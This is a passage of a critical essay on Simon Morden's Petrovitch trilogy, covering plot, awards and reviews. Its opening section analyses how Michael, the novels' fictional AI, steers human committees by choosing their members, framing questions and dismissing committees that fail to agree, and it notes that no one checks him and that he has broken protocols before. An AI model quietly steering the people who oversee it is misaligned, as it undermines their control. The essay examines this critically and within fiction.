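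Mendelane wants to be cautious, and Tabletop wants to threaten the Americans with everything the Freezone has. Moltzman asks why an overland search should take a week to arrive when the military could get there in hours. Michael calls this a good question, and Moltzman's reputation score goes up by a point. Tabletop complains that Lucy should never have gone to Alaska. Michael reminds her that an earlier committee, which included Petrovitch, approved the trip, but he concedes that the committee may not have had all the information it needed. He says he will dismiss these five and convene another committee if they can't reach a consensus.

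"No," says al-Ghazi. "We will decide." He cannot know whether other committees have already considered the matter. Michael then calls on Levantine, who has not yet spoken, and she sides with Tabletop. The committee agrees to demand that the Americans treat the disappearance as a crime and send an FBI agent to investigate, with someone from the Freezone observing. Michael announces that the vote is unanimous, and Petrovitch volunteers to go.

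This is the Freezone's 4,792nd committee, so if the count began after the events of the third novel, Michael has run more than one a day. He has no vote, but he chooses the voters, supplies most of what they know and frames the question. His power to start again with a new committee gives him still more influence. If the collective splits evenly on some question, all five members have to agree and nobody changes anybody's mind, then five people chosen at random have a 1 in 32 chance of all saying yes and the same chance of all saying no. Michael would need sixteen committees on average to get an answer, and either answer would be equally likely. But if he chose people with a 60 per cent chance of favouring yes, a unanimous yes would become more than seven times as likely as a unanimous no, and the first committee to agree would say yes about 88 times in 100. Real committees argue and persuade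 each other, as this one does, so he would need far fewer than sixteen. A small bias in the choice of members could still decide many questions.

Some of the limits on Michael are real. He can't act on a matter like this until five people agree. He says the rules let him dismiss a committee for failing to agree, but not for giving an answer he dislikes. There is a formal record, and members can question him. He also volunteers that his earlier information may have been incomplete. The rules bind Petrovitch too. As the person asking for help, he may answer the committee's questions but not plead his case.

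Michael seems to keep to these rules mainly because he and the members believe in them. Nobody in the scene checks his choice of names or counts the committees he has sent away. He and Petrovitch have broken rules before. Just before the committee meets, Michael asks how many protocols they will break this time, and whether it will be more than in "the Baku incident". Petrovitch says they will break all of them if they have to, then tells him to let the committee decide.

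The Americans send Newcomen, a junior agent who knows nothing about Alaska or missing persons. Petrovitch takes him to dinner and drugs him. While the drug takes effect, Petrovitch explains how well people in the Freezone look after one another, and that they all have a say in the big decisions, "which is pretty much how we ..." Tabletop then implants a tiny explosive beside Newcomen's heart to make sure that he looks for Lucy properly. Michael has been working out the odds of getting her and Petrovitch back, and the bomb is meant to improve those odds.

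## Reviews, the Philip K. Dick Award and later standing

Most critics enjoyed the trilogy but disagreed about how much it offered beyond the action. It won one major prize, the Philip K. Dick Award, in April 2012, and no other trilogy has won that award.

### The Philip K. Dick Award

Much of Dick's best work first came out in paperback and attracted little notice. After he died in 1982, his admirers founded an award for distinguished science fiction or fantasy that first appears in the United States as a paperback, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Philip K Dick Award*. This rule excludes the year's big American hardbacks. A small jury of writers and critics picks a winner and a runner-up, which receives a "special citation". The winner gets $1,000 in years when the organisers have collected enough money.

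The award's press release of 6 April 2012 appears in Norwescon's *Philip K. Dick Awards* (2013), from the convention near Seattle that hosts the ceremony. It names the Samuil Petrovitch trilogy as the winner and gives the special citation to Robert Jackson Bennett's *The Company Man*. The five other finalists, listed in Norwescon's *2011 Philip K. Dick Award Nominees Announced* (2012), were:

- *A Soldier's Duty* by Jean Johnson
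- *After the Apocalypse* by Maureen F. McHugh
- *Deadline* by Mira Grant
- *The Other* by Matthew Hughes
- *The Postmortal* by Drew Magary

Orbit had published three of the seven finalists and took both honours.

Sources disagree about who the judges were because the press release names two panels. Locus' *2012 Philip K. Dick Award Announced* (2012) lists the panel that included Bruce Bethke. SFScope's *2012 Philip K. Dick Award Winner* (2012) lists Scott Baker (chair), Mark Budz, Roby James, Darrell Schweitzer and Alice K. Turner. SFScope is right, since Norwescon lists Bethke's panel as the judges for the following year's award.

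Worlds Without End's *2011 Philip K. Dick Award Winner* noted that the prize had never gone to a trilogy before. SF Encyclopedia's list of winners, which runs to 2026, shows that no trilogy has won since. Other juries have chosen single volumes from series, such as Ramez Naam's *Apex*, the last book of a trilogy, which won in 2016.

The announcements don't explain the decision. It was possible because Orbit's schedule made all three novels eligible in the same year. It would also have been awkward to honour only the third book, *Degrees of Freedom*. Litten and tzerisle both liked it best but doubted that it would work for someone who hadn't read the other two.

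### The Clarke Award and the covers

Morden's publisher submitted *Equations of Life* for the 2012 Arthur C. Clarke Award, a British prize for science fiction novels. Some accounts of his career mistakenly say it was longlisted. Vector's *2012 Arthur C Clarke Award Submissions* (2012) includes the novel among 60 books from 25 imprints, but Vector explains that the list shows what publishers sent in and is not a longlist. Locus' *2012 Clarke Award Finalists* (2012) lists the six books the judges chose, and Morden's novel is not among them.

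One of the six was Magary's *The End Specialist*, the British title of *The Postmortal*. Two juries therefore considered Magary and Morden in the same year and reached opposite conclusions, although the Clarke judges considered only the first volume of the trilogy. The following year, *Thy Kingdom Come*, Morden's story collection about Armageddon, was one of 82 submissions. GamesRadar's *Arthur C Clarke Award Submissions Revealed* repeats the warning that submissions are not a longlist.

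The Science Fiction Awards Database lists only one other nomination for the trilogy. The Kitschies, a set of British awards, nominated Lauren Panepinto's geometric cover for *Equations of Life*. Reviewers were less keen on the covers. Hsiang called them "retina-wrenching", apparently with affection, but they gave tzerisle a headache, and tzerisle advised Morden to make Orbit pay for "real cover art" next time.

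### Originality

Orbit Books promoted the second novel with favourable lines from the Guardian, the Times, the Telegraph and the Financial Times. Most praise the pace or the plot. Publishers choose such lines selectively. Publishers Weekly, for example, had called *Equations of Life* "engrossing, if occasionally goofy", but Orbit quoted only "engrossing".

The A.V. Club's *Simon Morden: Equations Of Life* (2011) has the harshest verdict on originality. Its reviewer argues that genius heroes have to make mistakes or there is no plot, and that authors usually solve this by making them idiots about emotions. The reviewer complains that Morden does the same and leaves the genre's other formulas unchanged.

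Hsiang noticed just as much borrowing and enjoyed it. Orbit had been promoting Morden as the next Richard K. Morgan, author of the violent future thriller *Altered Carbon*, but Hsiang thought the book had more in common with the cyberpunk of the 1980s, in which hackers and criminals live among the ruins of a high-tech society. The courier who meets Petrovitch at the start closely resembles one in Neal Stephenson's *Snow Crash*. Litten, also approvingly, called the novel a throwback to the science fiction of the sixties and seventies.

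The critics mostly agree that Morden built the first book from familiar elements, but disagree about whether that matters. Oliver probably has the best answer. She found many of the characters commonplace, including the armed nun, but admired how Morden builds a closely knit plot from their interactions.

The charge of being formulaic is weaker against the trilogy as a whole, which the Philip K. Dick jury was judging. By the third book, Petrovitch and his friends are trying to run a city. The reviewer tzerisle had rarely seen science fiction about how people might build a government that serves them after a catastrophe, and ends the review by calling the book "not quite like anything I've read".

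### Plausibility

Publishers Weekly's reviewer found that a few moments in *Equations of Life* "border on deus ex machina", where help arrives from nowhere to rescue the characters, but didn't say which moments. The rescue at the church is not a good example, because Sonja had called her guards herself.

Petrovitch's physical endurance is harder to defend. He runs, fights and gets beaten for days with a heart that keeps stopping, which the A.V. Club's reviewer found "monstrously implausible" by the end. Hsiang found his mind harder to believe, since few people are so clever, resourceful and world-weary when they are "barely old enough to shave". charlesdee knew about these complaints and replied, "but hey, he's the hero."

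That is hardly an argument, but it describes how many people read thrillers. Both Hsiang and The Speculative Scotsman thought of *Crank*, a film in which Jason Statham plays a poisoned hitman who will die if his adrenaline drops. People don't watch *Crank* for medical accuracy. The failing heart in Morden's novel is similarly meant to keep Petrovitch moving and the reader worried, but each recovery makes the next collapse less worrying.

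Some reviewers defended the science. Brody judged it "pretty much correct", as he expected from an author with Morden's training. This is generous, since the whole of Japan sinks in the book, and Morden's background in geophysics makes that harder to excuse. Oliver's praise is narrower and more convincing. She describes herself as a mathematician, and she thought Morden used the mathematical terms plausibly, though most readers would not understand them.

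Morden's London also divided reviewers. The A.V. Club's reviewer thought the city was in remarkably good shape given that it had nearly been destroyed twenty years earlier. Leggett gave the novel three stars out of five and objected to the word "jihad". He felt Morden had "plonked" his inventions into the present, so that some things had advanced and others hadn't. Cipera loved the book but wanted to know more about the rest of the world. Litten called Morden's future cohesive and believable, but he had read all three volumes by then, and the later books may have filled in some of the gaps.

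### Petrovitch, the women and the Americans

Almost everyone likes Petrovitch. Even the A.V. Club's reviewer found him sympathetic, and Leggett called him "endearingly horrible". Leggett found his Russian swearing funny at first and then childish, while Hsiang looked the words up in online slang dictionaries. tzerisle came to admire him as an idealist who refuses to let power or fame seduce him. Litten thought he had acquired a moral compass only by the third book, but tzerisle believed he had integrity from the start. The first novel supports tzerisle's view, since the plot begins when Petrovitch risks his life for a stranger.

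The A.V. Club's reviewer dismissed the other characters as cartoons, "right down to the ugly American and the ass-kicking nun". Hsiang considered Madeleine the most memorable character in the book, but admitted that the plot goes over the top, "especially in regards to the female cast". Madeleine, for instance, is beautiful and wears form-fitting armour.

charlesdee explained the appeal, perhaps more frankly than Morden would have liked. He thought Morden had wired his hero straight into "the Y chromosomes of readers", who would love a geeky whiz kid with both an Amazonian nun and a crime boss's daughter devoted to him. He meant this as praise, but it is close to what a hostile critic would say.

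The later books give the women more to do. The Speculative Scotsman had hoped for this, having found the supporting cast interesting but undeveloped in the first volume. In the third, tzerisle enjoyed Tabletop, who moulds Petrovitch's plastic explosives into animals, and Valentina, who supplies her followers with red flags because the colour is traditional and "doesn't show blood". These details are still comic, but they give the women distinct personalities. Although Sonja runs the Freezone, her deception and her suicide both revolve around Petrovitch.

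Americans come off worse than anyone in the trilogy. charlesdee wrote that they "take a particular beating" in the first book, and added sarcastically that a United States run on religion and right-wing politics was hard to imagine. tzerisle, an American, didn't mind Morden making the country the worst power on Earth, but complained that President Mackensie, a leader driven mad by religious zeal, was an overused stereotype.

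Morden returned to the subject in *The Curve of the Earth*, where he introduces the American government with four hyphenated insults, from "ultra-conservative" to "crypto-theocratic". Zinos-Amaro found their repetition heavy-handed, but he thought the book worked best when Newcomen, the FBI agent, answers back and makes Petrovitch stop and think. No American in the trilogy gets nearly as much room to challenge Petrovitch in this way.

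### Depth

The A.V. Club's reviewer called Morden's work a "rollicking read" but said it seemed aimed at "a brainy audience and a brainless one at the same time". The reviewer would have accepted the cartoon characters in pure pulp, and would have been happier if Morden had aimed only to entertain. But Morden was also trying to make deeper points about loss, responsibility and technology, which the reviewer thought Morgan handled far better.

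John Clute, who wrote SF Encyclopedia's entry on Morden, also sees a serious writer and an entertainer in the same books, but is kinder about it. He thinks the need to entertain saves Morden from the gloom his dark view of the world might otherwise produce. He adds that "an underlying clarity of vision could at any moment break through unblinkered", which suggests he thinks it hasn't fully done so yet. The entry covers Morden's whole career, and Clute finds the Petrovitch books more interesting as science fiction than most of the rest.

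Each of them can find support in the trilogy. The Speculative Scotsman warned readers not to dismiss the first book as fluff, because actions have consequences in it. But Morden keeps the Church's test of Michael offstage, which he probably wouldn't have done with a gunfight. He could clearly have written the scene, since he gives Petrovitch and Father John a good argument about the test.

### Later attention

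Reviewers disagreed about which volume was best. tzerisle thought the second was filler, with violence for its own sake. Litten enjoyed the second as a thriller in the style of Michael Crichton or Robert Ludlum, and credited Morden with letting his characters grow. charlesdee preferred the first two to the third, which he thought dragged, but he had read the third months after the second and had trouble remembering what Armageddon was.

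After the award, the series gained one more novel, *The Curve of the Earth*. Keith Brooke called it "British science fiction at its gritty, hard-boiled best" in an April 2013 Guardian review, which he quotes in *Criticality*, a list of his own reviews. Zinos-Amaro, who hadn't read the trilogy, was entertained but found few radical ideas under the surface. He expected two more volumes, but SF Encyclopedia's bibliography, updated in September 2025, lists none. Morden moved on to other books, including a series about convicts building a base on Mars.

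The first novel has continued to find a few new readers. In 2016, Speculiction's reviewer called Petrovitch the "nerdy Russian cousin of James Bond" and admired Morden's assurance, but lost interest as the story left the everyday world behind. In 2020, Oliver thought many of the novel's themes still resonated. She named gang warfare, the gap between the very rich and the very poor, and the loss of green spaces, but not artificial intelligence. Scholars who study AI in fiction seem to have written little or nothing about the New Machine Jihad.
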